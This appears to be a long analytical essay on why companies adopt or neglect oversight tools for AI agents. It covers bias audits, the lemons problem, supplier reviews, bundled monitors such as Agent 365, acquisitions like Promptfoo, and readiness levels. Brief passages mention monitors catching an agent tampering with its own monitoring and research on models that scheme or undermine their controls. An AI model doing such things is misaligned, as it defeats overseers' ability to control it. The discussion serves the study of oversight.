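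Deployers can also reasonably fear that people will quote a finding out of context. If a tool passes 65 of 100 applicants from one group and two of four from another, the smaller group's selection rate is 0.77 times the larger group's, which looks like discrimination. If it had passed one more of the four, the smaller group would have had the higher rate. A headline is unlikely to include this. An audit also doesn't show whether the human recruiters that the software replaced were more biased, because employers don't have to publish the same figures for them.

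These concerns would keep some firms silent even if buyers knew that every firm had been tested. In the model above, suppose that publishing reduces a firm's payoff by 0.1, because it gives away trade secrets or invites unfair criticism. A firm with a quality of 0.2 would get 0.1 by publishing. It would get the same by staying silent, because silent firms would range in quality from 0 to 0.2 and average 0.1. The bottom fifth of firms would therefore stay silent. If publishing reduced payoffs by more, better firms would stay silent too, so buyers should be careful about treating silence as proof of a serious problem.

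### Companies that let outsiders in

Some companies publish audits that no law requires. Of the first 19 audits that Groves and colleagues found, five came from software vendors, which Local Law 144 doesn't cover. Groves and colleagues presume that the vendors wanted an advantage over competitors. A vendor sells to many employers that may need an audit, so publishing one can help it win sales, and those count under S in the adoption condition. An employer that only uses the software has less to gain because few applicants will read its audit.

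One employer posted an audit along with a long statement that the law did not cover its tool. It may have posted the audit as a precaution, since the law's scope was unclear and a published audit reduced the risk of a fine. A published audit therefore doesn't prove that the law covered an employer.

Other companies became more open once an audit was under way. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that some clients were "frugal" with their data at first but gave full access after early results pointed to a problem. Another described clients who went from denial to despair and finally to acceptance. These clients apparently came to care more about finding the cause than guarding their data. However, giving access to an auditor they had hired is a much smaller step than making the results public.

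Leading AI developers have let Apollo Research test their models before release. They gain expertise and can point to the testing when customers or governments ask about safety. But developers often keep some influence over what assessors publish, so the testing can fall short of independent scrutiny.

### How well this explains the neglect of oversight tools

A bias audit exposes a company more than most oversight tools do because it produces a public number that regulators and lawyers already know how to use. VERITAS entries can stay private until a customer or regulator demands them. V is therefore probably lower for a recorder like VERITAS than for an audit with a public report, though a cautious deployer may not see the difference.

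If avoiding scrutiny were the main obstacle, small projects should have much more success with tools that keep everything private. Yet Kwon's ClevAgent, Mahalingam's MartinLoop and Spradling's loop detector had no known independent deployer, though none of them requires a deployer to publish anything. Three tools are a small sample, but something other than fear of outside scrutiny must be keeping deployers from adopting these.

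The view works better as an explanation of why companies that already monitor their AI systems don't let anyone else check the results. For them, q is high enough for V to matter. A builder could test this by offering similar deployers the same tool in two versions, one that keeps all records private and one that lets outsiders check them. If far more deployers kept using the private version, V would be an obstacle. If hardly any used either, removing the outside checks would not help the builder find users.

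## The view that small projects have not earned buyers' trust

Tools that keep all their records private also struggle to find users, so the problem may be the tools and the people who make them. A deployer that looks into VERITAS finds an unknown developer, code that has not yet had an independent security audit, and no existing customer it could call. It can't tell whether the tool is good or bad, so a careful buyer should set q, its estimate of the chance that the tool will work, fairly low. On this view, deployers are behaving sensibly, and builders have not yet given them a reason to adopt the tools.

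### The market for lemons

The economist George Akerlof set out the theory in 1970 using the example of second-hand cars. Bad ones are called "lemons" in American slang. Suppose cars are worth between $0 and $20,000 to their owners, with every value equally likely, and each is worth 50% more to a buyer. Owners know what their cars are worth, but buyers don't. At a price of $10,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. Those cars are worth an average of $5,000 to their owners and $7,500 to buyers, so nobody should pay $10,000. If the price falls to $7,500, the owners of the better cars among these won't sell either, and the average value drops again. The same problem arises at any price, so no cars sell, although every sale could have left both sides better off.

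Most real markets survive because sellers of good products find ways to stand out. *A Market for Lemons?* (2024), which applies the lemons idea to AI in entrepreneurship research, mentions car dealers' guarantees as one way. A guarantee is convincing because it costs the seller of a bad car more than the seller of a good one. It is less convincing from a solo developer, who could promise to cover a $1 million loss but probably couldn't pay it.

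Many oversight tools are free, so distrust lowers q, the deployer's estimate of the chance that a tool works, rather than the price. If a quarter of the tools work and a deployer can't tell which, it should set q at 0.25 for all of them. The example deployer would then expect to lose $60,000 by adopting a tool, even with no legal exposure or disclosure cost (E = V = 0). It would therefore turn down even a tool that works, which would have left it $240,000 better off.

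Careful builders also have less reason to continue, because someone who spends a year making a tool reliable gets the same trust from buyers as someone who spends a month making one that looks reliable. If the careful builders give up first, the share of good tools falls, and so does buyers' trust.

Published test results don't necessarily earn buyers' trust. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) describes a simulated market for AI systems in which some low-quality systems match the good ones on accuracy, which outside tests can measure, but are worse in another respect. A monitor could likewise do well on a benchmark and still misjudge a particular company's agents.

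A car's owner at least knows whether it runs. In 2008 Ian Grigg, who writes about financial cryptography, argued that with security products the seller often doesn't know either. These products are supposed to prevent rare events, and a quiet year may just be luck. Suppose a deployer without a monitor has a 20% chance of a serious incident each year, and a working monitor cuts that to 2%. After one year without an incident, a deployer that started with q at 0.25 should raise it to

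(0.25 × 0.98) / (0.25 × 0.98 + 0.75 × 0.80) = 0.29

Five quiet years would bring it only to 0.48. The builder learns just as slowly from that customer's experience, although tests with planted failures can speed up learning.

Record-keeping tools have less of this problem, since anyone can alter an entry in a VERITAS log and see whether the checker detects the change. A buyer would more likely doubt that VERITAS fits the firm's systems or that El-Bey will still be maintaining it in two years.

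### How little evidence comes with the tools

Builders of tools for responsible AI often publish no evidence that their tools work. Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, reviewed 226 such tools, including checklists, documentation templates and software that tests for bias. For each one they looked for any sign that its makers had checked whether people could use it or whether it did any good. They found such a sign for 82 tools, or 36%. (The paper says the other tools number 151, but its own figures imply 144.)

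The standard was lenient, accepting tests of the code and worked hypothetical cases as well as experiments, pilots and reports of real use. Model Cards, a well-known format for describing an AI model's purpose and limits, qualified with two hypothetical cases. VERITAS, with its 660 passing tests, would probably have qualified too. Of the 82 tools, only 19 dealt with deploying an AI system and 22 with monitoring it afterwards, the stages that matter most to deployers.

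Some of the other 144 may work well. The researchers relied on each tool's documentation, so they would have missed later studies by outsiders. They suspect that busy organisations won't look for such studies, which seems plausible, but they didn't test it. They also drew their sample from academic literature, so it isn't a sample of small safety projects.

Even makers who evaluate their tools tend to test whether people find them easy to use. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) analysed 37 publications that discuss such evaluations. Most focused on usability and gave little attention to whether the tools changed how people develop AI. Ease of use lowers the costs K and R in the adoption condition, but it doesn't show that a tool prevents losses.

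Professional AI auditors have similar doubts. For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), Ojewale, Steed and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners at 24 organisations and catalogued the tools available to them. The 2024 version covers 390 tools (the final version, from 2025, covers 435). Of the 390, 184 help auditors set or manage standards and 116 help them measure how a system performs. Only 43 help them discover harms, 13 help people press for changes afterwards, and two help communicate the results.

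The interviewees often wanted something else, such as access to companies' data. Many lacked it, and one wished for a way to force companies to hand it over. A government auditor said that 90% of the work was figuring out what the tables and columns in a dataset meant, yet the researchers found no tools for managing or processing audit data. *Technical AI Governance in Practice*, a later workshop paper by Ojewale, adds that evaluation tools often work in only one language, which would be a serious gap for a bank whose customers write to its assistant in English and Spanish.

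Auditors frequently built their own tools instead. One said that existing tools "would just complicate that process". Another, at a start-up, doubted that some popular methods were valid, and others worried that tools were poorly maintained. One internal auditor liked having a home-made system for a reason other than distrust. Colleagues couldn't easily go elsewhere for a second opinion, which gave the audit team more influence.

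These people wanted more scrutiny of AI, so a wish to avoid it can't explain why they passed over so many tools. Like the Terminal Bench reviewer's "graveyard", their experience suggests that many tools don't meet users' needs. However, Ojewale and colleagues found most interviewees through their own professional contacts, and auditors have different needs from a company that wants to supervise its agents. But many auditors do use existing tools. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) surveyed 152 practitioners and found that 62% used existing tools such as IBM's AI Fairness 360.

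### What a buyer asks of a small supplier

A deployer also has to trust the supplier. Large companies usually put new suppliers through a review, and a solo developer will have trouble with most of it.

| What the buyer asks for | What the buyer fears | What a solo developer can offer |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | The developer falls ill, loses interest or takes a job | Open code, or a second maintainer |
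| Outside security audit | The tool gives attackers a way in | A report, if a donor pays for it |
| Certification | The supplier handles data carelessly | Little at first |
| Insurance | The supplier can't pay for damage it causes | A small policy |
| Support | The tool fails at night and stops the agents | Help when the developer is awake |
| Reference customers | The tool works only for its builder | None at first |

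If the developer stops maintaining an open-source tool, a customer's own engineers can take over, but the customer then pays for work it hoped to avoid. An established foundation can give a tool a more permanent home. The Linux Foundation, for example, hosts AI Fairness 360. One journalist told Ojewale and colleagues that tools should carry expiry dates so that nobody relies on an abandoned one.

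Certification takes time as well as money. American buyers often ask software suppliers for a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines how the supplier protects customers' data. The more demanding kind covers several months of operation, so a new supplier can't get one at short notice. Buyers should also check what an audit covered. Costanza-Chock and colleagues warn that claims about audits of AI systems are hard to verify without clear standards, and a tool builder's claim that its software has been "audited" can be just as vague.

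These costs burden the smallest suppliers most. To use invented figures, an audit, a certificate and insurance might together cost $60,000 a year. A supplier with six customers paying $10,000 each would spend all its revenue on these three things, while a supplier with 600 customers would spend $100 per customer.

### The first customer

A reference customer reassures a buyer in a way that paperwork can't, because a similar company has already taken the risk. But a small project has no existing customer to offer when its first potential buyer wants to speak to one.

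Suppose the example deployer would raise q from 0.25 to 0.45 if a similar company had used the tool for a year. With E and V still at zero, it would then expect to gain $20,000 by adopting. Deployers like this would all be willing to adopt second, but none would adopt first, because the first customer expects to lose $60,000. If ten others followed the first customer, they would expect to gain $200,000 in total, but the first customer would receive none of it.

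A builder or donor could break the circle by paying the first customer's integration cost. Without the $60,000 for K, the example deployer would break even at a q of 0.25. El-Bey's plan to spend the second $25,000 of funding connecting VERITAS to someone else's agent takes this approach, though the sum is less than half of K in the example. But a customer who got the tool for free and had someone else install it is a less persuasive reference than one who paid.

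Builders can also start with organisations they already know, or with small companies that don't review their suppliers. These customers are easier to win, but a bank will probably want a reference from another bank. Builders could also ask an established company to include the tool in something it already sells.

### Whether selling the tools would help

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, thinks some safety projects should become businesses. Revenue would help with several of the problems above, since it can pay for support staff, certificates and a second maintainer. In *The case for AGI safety products*, Hobbhahn himself argues mainly that companies can learn from paying customers, who report failures that researchers wouldn't have thought of and whose agents produce far more data than a laboratory can. A company that learns to catch leaked passwords for many customers may get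 better at catching the much rarer agent that deliberately evades oversight. He also thinks investors generally provide money faster than donors do, and estimates that automated safety work could use $10 million to $100 million of computing in 2026 or 2027.

All this depends on whether lessons from everyday failures carry over to the dangerous ones. Hobbhahn considers monitoring the most obvious case where they would, but says this "has not yet been verified in practice". Hobbhahn writes that if too little carries over, turning research into a product is a distraction.

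Revenue can also pull a project away from safety. Hobbhahn gives the example of an organisation that sells safety tests to AI developers, who then ask for tests of what their models can do and pay more for those. Another organisation might find that AI developers are too small a market and drift towards what ordinary businesses want. Almost every such step comes with an argument that it will help safety in the long run, and Hobbhahn worries about motivated reasoning.

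A commenter who was considering building safety monitors suggested that if unreliable agents make companies cautious, a good monitor might mainly lead them to use more AI, which would make developing it more profitable. Someone replying from Apollo's side agreed that monitors could make commercial AI more useful but thought they were unlikely to advance the most capable models. Another commenter saw little harm in drifting from safety work, because a company could build whatever sells and return to safety later with more money and staff. That works only if the company still wants to return, and Hobbhahn's warning about motivated reasoning is a reason to doubt that it would.

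Apollo took Hobbhahn's side of the argument in January 2026, when it left its nonprofit sponsor and became a public benefit corporation, a company that can make profits but has a public purpose written into its charter. Apollo Research (2026) explained that demand for its work was growing and that a nonprofit would struggle to meet it. Apollo also set up a separate product team and new governance rules to protect its mission. Luthien, another small safety project, is making the same change. Its charter lets an outside body elect a director to guard the mission, but Luthien has put off the appointment without setting a date.

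### What Apollo's monitor has shown so far

Apollo Research's product, Watcher, monitors AI agents that write code. In *Apollo x Tailscale* (February 2026), Apollo announced it jointly with Tailscale, a networking company whose gateway collects agents' logs for Watcher to analyse. Apollo offered early access and asked for development partners. According to Apollo's *Watcher is now self-serve*, anyone can now install it for free in under a minute. The standard version sends data to Apollo's cloud, but Apollo's *AI Agent Monitoring* says customers can also run everything themselves, which should make a security review easier.

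Watcher Live, the part that blocks actions, first applies fixed rules, which settle about 55% of actions. A cheap AI model screens the rest and passes about 6% of all actions to a stronger model for the final decision. Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* reports that Watcher Live caught 92.9% of high-severity failures and blocked none of the harmless actions in the test. It added 3–5% to the cost of running the agents and 6–8% to their running time. A deployer that spends $200,000 a year on coding agents would pay an extra $6,000 to $10,000 a year for computing.

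These are good results, but they come from Apollo's own tests. Apollo created the 1,965 test cases by inserting failures into real coding sessions, including some of its own, and measured cost and delay on 7,500 actions by its own agents. It also chose Watcher's models and thresholds to do well on these evaluations, so the monitor may do worse elsewhere. The headline figures leave out failures of medium severity, where it is harder to say what a monitor should block.

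In early December 2026, Apollo's announcements and product page named no customers for Watcher and gave no figures on its use. Tailscale connected its gateway to Watcher, but that doesn't mean Tailscale relies on it. Watcher may well have users who prefer not to be named. So far, it shows that a safety project can turn its research into a finished product, but not that independent deployers will keep using it. Apollo also has staff, funding and a reputation that El-Bey lacks, so even if Watcher succeeds, a solo developer might not be able to do the same.

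Apollo Research mentions that security buyers find it hard to judge what Watcher is worth, because nobody can easily say what a given bad action would have cost. In the adoption condition, this is uncertainty about B, and trust alone wouldn't remove it. A deployer could be sure that a monitor works and still not know whether $160,000 is a reasonable amount to spend on it.

There is little sign yet that Watcher has pulled Apollo away from safety research. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes a research programme on whether future models will scheme, meaning pursue hidden goals. In November, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six staff would spend four months inside OpenAI checking whether its models try to undermine their own alignment or controls. But Watcher's basic version is free, and commercial pressure may come later.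 Most of the 13 kinds of failure that Watcher Live targets are ordinary security problems such as leaked data and deleted files, though one is an agent tampering with its own monitoring. Apollo has also tested the built-in monitors of Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents, which do much the same job as Watcher, so it now has a commercial interest in the results of such tests.

### Unproven tools can still be good

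The lemons argument explains why a deployer might start with a low q, but it doesn't justify leaving q low. A week of an engineer's time costs $2,400 at $60 an hour. Suppose a week's trial has a one-in-ten chance of raising q to 0.6, which would make the tool worth $80,000 to a deployer with no legal exposure or disclosure cost. On average, the deployer would have to try ten tools, at a cost of $24,000, to find one such tool. On these figures, a deployer that never tries any tools is missing an opportunity. A manager could reasonably answer that the engineers have more urgent work, or that a week is too short to learn much about rare failures.

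Deployers may also be holding small projects to a higher standard than large suppliers, whose reputation doesn't show that their tools work. Ojewale and colleagues found that auditors questioned the methods of tools for measuring AI performance, and that very large companies had built many of the most popular ones. Meta's free monitor also raised many false alarms in Uber's tests.

A supplier's size tells a buyer something about whether the supplier will still be there next year. The estimate q combines the chance that the tool works now with the chance that its supplier keeps it working. Suppose a large company and a solo developer offer equally good tools, each with a 60% chance of working. If the large company is 95% likely to maintain its tool, q is 0.6 × 0.95, or 0.57. If the solo developer is 50% likely to do so, q is 0.30. With E and V at zero, the example deployer needs a q above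 0.4, so it would accept the large company's tool and refuse the solo developer's, even though it judges the two tools equally good.

More testing might not change that decision. If new results raised the chance that the solo developer's tool works from 60% to 75%, q would rise only to 0.375. If a second maintainer instead raised the chance of continued upkeep from 50% to 70%, q would rise to 0.42 and the deployer would adopt the tool.

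## The view that large suppliers already meet the demand

If the bank decides to monitor its mortgage assistant, its engineers will probably look first at companies the bank already pays. Its cloud provider sells a monitor, and the company that protects its network may sell one too. If one of these is good enough, nobody at the bank will look for VERITAS. On this view, deployers do buy oversight tools, but from suppliers they already use rather than from small projects. That would also explain why small projects struggle even when their tools keep all records private, since large suppliers sell private monitoring too.

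### What deployers can buy in late 2026

In May 2026 Microsoft began selling Agent 365, which lists the agents a company runs, records their activity and lets administrators restrict or block them. According to Microsoft (2026), it costs $15 a month for each person who manages agents or uses them for work. In November the company extended it to agents built with Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's technology, among others, though much of this was still in preview. On some platforms, administrators can see what someone asked an agent, what it did, which tools it called and whether it succeeded (Microsoft, 2026), which is much the same information that a VERITAS receipt holds.

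Other large companies sell some oversight tools. OpenAI is adding security tests and reporting to Frontier, its platform for running agents at work. Security companies sell filters that block attacks on AI systems, and firms that monitor ordinary computer systems have added AI features. *The 10 Coolest AI Observability And Governance Tools Of 2026 (So Far)* (Whiting, 2026) also lists several specialised start-ups, including Arize and Braintrust.

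Smaller firms also have cheap options. In October 2026 the software company Codenotary launched AgentMon Start, which monitors the agents that developers use to write code. *Codenotary launches AgentMon Start for small businesses* (Lagonsin, 2026) gives a starting price of $15 per user per month, with three devices free for the first six months. A firm with 20 developers would pay $3,600 a year, the same as for 60 hours of engineering at $60 an hour. The software works with more than 16 agents and models, detects passwords in prompts, and logs which files an agent opened or changed. All the data stays on the firm's own network, and the firm doesn't need a security team to run the software.

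AgentMon Start also tracks how much each team spends on AI. Agent 365 is gaining a similar feature, and Runlayer's dashboard already has one. A manager who cares little about safety may still want to track spending, so these products have a selling point that a pure audit log lacks.

### How much deployers spend

Gartner (2026), a research firm that advises both buyers and sellers of software, forecast in August that spending on securing AI would reach $2.8 billion in 2026, up 83% in a year. In July, Gartner (2026) forecast spending of $64 billion on AI models and platforms. By these forecasts, deployers spend between four and five cents on security for every dollar they spend on the AI itself.

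Only $275 million of the $2.8 billion is for governance platforms, which keep an inventory of a company's AI systems and check that they follow its rules. Six months earlier, Gartner's *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026) had put the year's spending on AI governance at $492 million. The two figures may cover different things, but the gap is large enough to treat both as rough. Almost half of the August total is in a category called "other". Gartner benefits from interest in fast-growing markets because companies pay it for advice about them.

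Microsoft's usage figures are larger and harder to interpret. Customers had registered more than 50 million agents by November. Duprey (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Just Revealed 50 Million AI Agents*, quotes the company as telling investors that customers had audited 7.6 billion agent activities with its software. "Audited" presumably means that the software logged the activities, since no staff could read billions of entries.

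Many registered agents may also do very little. Microsoft reported in *Introducing the First Frontier Suite built on Intelligence + Trust* that it had more than 500,000 agents of its own, which together gave employees about 65,000 responses a day. At most about 13% of them answered anyone on a typical day, though others may have worked in the background. Microsoft's customers want a list of their agents, but the number of registered agents doesn't show how many customers examine what their agents do.

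### Three small companies that larger ones bought

Large suppliers often buy oversight tools instead of building them. Lakera, CalypsoAI and Promptfoo all had investors and paying customers before larger companies bought them, so all three were in a much stronger position than El-Bey.

Lakera makes a filter that blocks attacks on AI systems as they run, and a service that tests systems before launch. Check Point (2025), a security company that protects more than 100,000 organisations, announced in September 2025 that it would buy Lakera and build its AI security research around it. The companies did not disclose the price, but Calcalist's *Check Point acquires Lakera in $300 million deal to expand AI security* gives an estimate of $300 million. Check Point has since renamed the products, which ITPro's *Check Point buys Lakera to secure the full enterprise AI lifecycle* called Lakera Red and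 Lakera Guard. Check Point's announcement now calls them Check Point AI Red Teaming and Check Point AI Agent Security.

Check Point says that Lakera's software detects more than 98% of attacks and wrongly flags fewer than 0.5% of harmless inputs. If staff had to review every flag, the example deployer would lose money at any false-alarm rate above about 0.22%, so the software might not pay for itself even if the seller's figures are accurate.

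CalypsoAI sold similar products. F5, whose equipment and software manage traffic to websites and applications, agreed to buy it in September 2025 for $180 million, according to CalypsoAI. An F5 executive told SiliconANGLE (2025) that the company now had "something we can sell out there straight away". Within three weeks, F5 (2025) completed the purchase and introduced F5 AI Guardrails and F5 AI Red Team. F5 advertises both as not tied to any one model provider. Neither F5 nor Check Point published a product price with its announcement, so outsiders can't tell whether the purchases lowered or raised the tools' prices.

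Promptfoo is the most interesting case for small projects because Ian Webster wrote it on nights and weekends while leading an AI engineering team at Discord, a chat service, according to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*. It tests AI applications, including with simulated attacks, while developers are still building them. Promptfoo had 23 staff when OpenAI agreed to buy it in March 2026. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, Webster and D'Angelo reported that more than 350,000 developers had used the tool and that teams at over 25% of the Fortune 500, or about 125 companies, relied on it. The Next Web gives lower figures of 125,000 developers and just over 30 Fortune 500 companies, perhaps from an earlier count.

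Even the lower figures show that a solo developer's tool can spread widely without a large supplier's backing. Promptfoo was free, ran on the developer's own computer and helped people finish a product they were already building. It also found faults before launch, when a company had little to hide.

OpenAI (2026) said it would build Promptfoo's tests into Frontier and continue the free version. In June, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was winding down Evals, its own testing product, and recommended that customers move to Promptfoo. The small company's tool had replaced the large supplier's. Users could still run it for free with other companies' models, but it no longer had an independent owner.

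Several other companies have been bought in the same way. Whiting reports that the database company ClickHouse bought Langfuse in January 2026 and that Cisco bought Galileo in April. SecurityWeek counted 13 deals involving AI companies among the 426 it tracked in 2025, up from eight the year before. A sale can bring a tool to thousands of deployers that would never have signed a contract with its original maker, so large suppliers can be a small project's route to customers as well as its competitors. But none of these products was mainly a way for outsiders to check on a deployer, so the deals do little to address El-Bey's concern.

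Some start-ups still do well as independent companies. Braintrust raised $80 million in February 2026, and Deloitte Canada began reselling Arize's software in May. Large suppliers have therefore left room in the market for newcomers, at least for those with plenty of money or an established partner.

### Why a weaker tool can win

A deployer that switches on its existing supplier's monitor usually needs no new contract. It also gives no new company access to its data, so the security team has less to review. Integrating a small project's tool can cost more than the tool is worth, while the supplier's monitor may take almost no work to integrate. Microsoft promises that customers can oversee agents from partners such as Zendesk with "no integration work by IT or security teams".

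Getting Agent 365 can lower a company's total bill. Microsoft includes it in a bundle, Microsoft 365 E7, that sells for $99 per user per month. Redress Compliance's *What Microsoft 365 E7 Is and Why It Exists* lists the separate prices of the parts: $60 for the E5 suite of office and security software, $30 for the Copilot assistant, $12 for tools that manage logins and access, and $15 for Agent 365. A company that wanted only the first three would pay $102 for them separately, so it would save $3 per user per month by buying the bundle. A company that wanted only E5 would pay $39 more for the bundle.

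Microsoft says its customers don't want "multiple tools stitched together". This is a seller's account of what buyers want, and Microsoft gives resellers nearly the same line to use in their pitches. The claim is still plausible, given how much work each new supplier creates.

A bundled tool doesn't have to be the best one to be adopted. *99 US-Dollar per User per Month* quotes licensing experts who, in an early assessment, called Agent 365 promising but not yet mature and warned companies against rushing to install it everywhere. The adoption condition shows how much weaker a bundled tool could be and still be adopted. Suppose a supplier's monitor would prevent $300,000 of losses a year if it works, and a small project's tool would prevent $400,000. The deployer sets q at 0.6 for both. The supplier's monitor needs no integration and its findings stay private, so K and V are zero.

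| Tool | q × B | K | R | E | V | First-year result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small project's tool, open to outside checks | $240,000 | $60,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 | $40,000 | −$10,000 |
| Small project's tool, private | $240,000 | $60,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 | $0 | +$30,000 |
| Supplier's weaker monitor | $180,000 | $0 | $100,000 | $50,000 | $0 | +$30,000 |

The supplier's monitor prevents a quarter less, but its net benefit equals the private tool's and exceeds the open one's by $40,000. The small project is at a greater disadvantage if the deployer already uses the supplier's monitor. Replacing it with the private tool would add $60,000 of protection in the first year but cost $60,000 to integrate, leaving no net gain. Running both would also mean reviewing two sets of alerts. If that doubled R, adding the second tool would lose the deployer $100,000.

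A deployer that plans two years ahead would choose the better tool. It pays K only once, so over that period the private tool would earn $120,000 and the supplier's monitor $60,000. Bundling helps the large supplier most when a deployer plans one year at a time or doubts that a small supplier will last. The assumption that q is equal for both tools also favors the small project, because many deployers would trust Microsoft's monitor more than one from a developer they don't know.

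A similar dispute arose over office chat software in 2020, when Slack complained to the European Commission that Microsoft was using its office suite to push Teams, a rival product. In 2025 Microsoft made binding commitments to sell the suite in Europe without Teams at a lower price. Slack survived, but the remedy took five years, longer than most small safety projects could wait.

### What a supplier's own monitor leaves out

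The customer who got bad mortgage advice can't log in to the bank's Agent 365 account. If the bank hands over records from it, the customer has to trust that Microsoft recorded events correctly and that the bank supplied all of them. These records are probably more trustworthy than a log kept by the bank's own engineers, since Microsoft has little reason to falsify records for a bank's benefit, but they are less reassuring if Microsoft's software might be at fault.

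Suppliers could fix part of this with little effort by publishing their logs' fingerprints, as VERITAS does. Outsiders would still have to trust the supplier about what went into the log, unless someone else kept a second record to compare it with.

A supplier may also have a stake in what its monitor finds. OpenAI is buying Promptfoo, a tool that companies use to test applications built on OpenAI's models and on its rivals'. If the tests showed that a rival's model leaked customers' data half as often as OpenAI's, OpenAI could lose sales by making that result easy to see. TinyFish's *OpenAI buys Promptfoo* argues that the tool was valuable because it was neutral, and notes that OpenAI had announced no formal separation between the free project and its own platform. By default, an OpenAI model also decides whether a simulated attack succeeded. That model might share blind spots with the OpenAI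 models it grades, although users can set their own grading rules.

Nobody has shown that OpenAI has biased Promptfoo's results. The code is public, so anyone can inspect it or start an independent copy. TinyFish replies that copying the code is easy but that a copy would have to win over the project's 248 contributors and its users. TinyFish's *Who owns the trust layer* compares the situation with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated and inflated many of the ratings. The comparison is imperfect because a deployer chooses its own monitor and suffers if the monitor misses something, so the deployer has some reason to replace a bad one.

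Microsoft has a different conflict of interest. It is adding a feature to Agent 365 that estimates whether a company's AI spending is worthwhile. Duprey reports that Microsoft is also moving towards charging customers by how much AI they use, so it stands to earn more if that estimate is favourable.

Owning the model can also help a supplier build a better monitor. Webster and D'Angelo say that joining OpenAI gives them access to research on the models and the systems that run them, which an outside company might never get. A deployer could reasonably accept the supplier's conflict of interest in return for a monitor that catches more.

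Deployers that won't accept oversight tools from their model's developer can buy them from F5, Check Point or Codenotary, whose main business is not selling AI models. Records that outsiders can check without trusting the deployer or its supplier are much harder to find, and VERITAS is meant to provide them.

### Substitution or avoidance?

Private monitoring appears to be spreading faster than public verification. This would likely happen if deployers take whatever their suppliers include, since suppliers include private monitors. It would also likely happen if deployers avoid scrutiny, because a private test lets them hide bad results.

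A large supplier could separate the two explanations with an experiment. Microsoft, for example, could give 1,000 deployers a free option that lets their customers and auditors verify agents' records, and switch it on by default for a random half. The supplier, the software and the integration work would be the same for everyone. If deployers mostly accept what comes in the bundle, most would leave the setting as they found it. If they want to avoid scrutiny, many of those who had it on would switch it off, and few of the others would switch it on. Microsoft would have to ask deployers why they switched it off, since some might be following a lawyer's advice about lawsuits rather than worrying about their reputation.

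Builders could collect simpler evidence by checking back a year later with deployers that turned them down. If a deployer had since bought its cloud provider's monitor, that would support the view that small projects lose to a substitute. If it still had no monitor, that would suggest the obstacle was cost, doubts about such tools or a lack of interest. Some evidence fits the second outcome, since the financial institutions that Karaosman and colleagues studied did little to monitor their AI models, and some business agents come with guardrails that customers have to set up themselves. If many customers never do, large suppliers have made oversight available without meeting much demand for it.

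## What a demonstration run by the builder can show

If no outside company agrees to try VERITAS, El-Bey plans to demonstrate it on an agent that El-Bey runs, which the application on Manifund called a weaker proof point. How much weaker depends on what a buyer wants to know. Before a bank relies on an oversight tool, it needs five things to be true:

- The mechanism works, so the tool records or flags what its builder says it does.
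- The tool can connect to someone else's system, with that company's own logins, networks and old software.
- The tool holds up when the deployer would rather leave something out.
- Staff act on what the tool reports.
- The company still uses the tool after the trial.

A tool can succeed at one of these and fail at another. For example, a monitor could catch every bad mortgage recommendation but send its alerts to a mailbox that nobody opens.

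### Four kinds of test

In a builder-run demonstration, the builder chooses the agent, the tasks and the day. In a supported pilot, an outside company tries the tool on its own system while the builder's engineers install it and fix whatever breaks. In an unsupported deployment, the company gets only the help any customer would get. A renewed contract comes later, when someone who controls the budget decides to keep paying for the tool.

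| Test | Mechanism works | Connects to another system | Holds against a reluctant deployer | Staff act on it | Still in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder-run demonstration | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Supported pilot | Yes | Partly | Rarely | Partly | No |
| Unsupported deployment | Yes, if someone checks | Yes | Only with a second record | Yes, if someone measures it | Partly |
| Renewed contract | Weakly | Yes | No | Weakly | Yes |

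A tool that passes a later test might still fail an earlier one. A company may renew a monitor that misses half of all failures because a customer asks on a questionnaire whether the company has one. A careful test run by the builder can be better evidence than a renewal that the mechanism works.

None of the four does much to test what happens when the deployer is reluctant. A bank could secretly leave one agent off the recorder, complete a pilot and renew the contract for years. It would look like a satisfied customer, and it might even prefer a tool that was easy to bypass.

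It can be hard to tell a supported trial from an unsupported one, and American weapons law has a sensible rule. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, the contractor's employees may not take part in the operational test of a major weapon, except to give help that the military also plans to have from them in combat. By the same logic, El-Bey could answer the phone during a trial if every later customer could phone too. But if El-Bey spent three weeks in the first customer's office and the second customer got a manual, the second customer would learn little about installation from the first trial.

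### NASA's readiness levels

Engineers use technology readiness levels to describe how far a technology has progressed, including after its first demonstration. Level 1 is a basic principle, and level 9 is a system that has worked in a real mission. According to NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*, Stan Sadin, a researcher at the agency, devised a seven-level scale in 1974. NASA adopted a nine-level version in the 1990s, and other industries took it up.

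The top four levels are the most relevant here. The table summarises the software standards in the National Research Council's *Definitions of Technology Readiness Levels* (2008) and adds a rough equivalent for oversight tools.

| Level | Standard for software | Rough equivalent for an oversight tool |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | A prototype handles realistic problems at full scale | Builder-run demonstration on a realistic agent |
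| 7 | A prototype with all its key functions works with operational systems | Supported pilot |
| 8 | The finished, documented software passes tests in simulated operations | A product that a deployer could install alone |
| 9 | The system has worked in a real mission, and engineers are in place to support it | Unsupported deployment on real work |

On this scale, El-Bey's fallback would bring VERITAS to about level 6, no matter how many automated tests its code passes. Level 9 also requires continuing engineering support, which a solo developer will find hard to promise.

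*Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2021) adapts the scale to AI and treats a system as only as ready as its least ready part. A polished recorder is therefore still half-finished if its connection to the bank's agents is half-finished. The paper also describes the handoff from research to product as a common point of failure, sometimes called "the valley of death", because managers struggle to commit money and staff to it. Its example is a handoff between teams in one organisation, whereas a small safety project has to hand its tool to a different company, whose managers have made no commitment to it.

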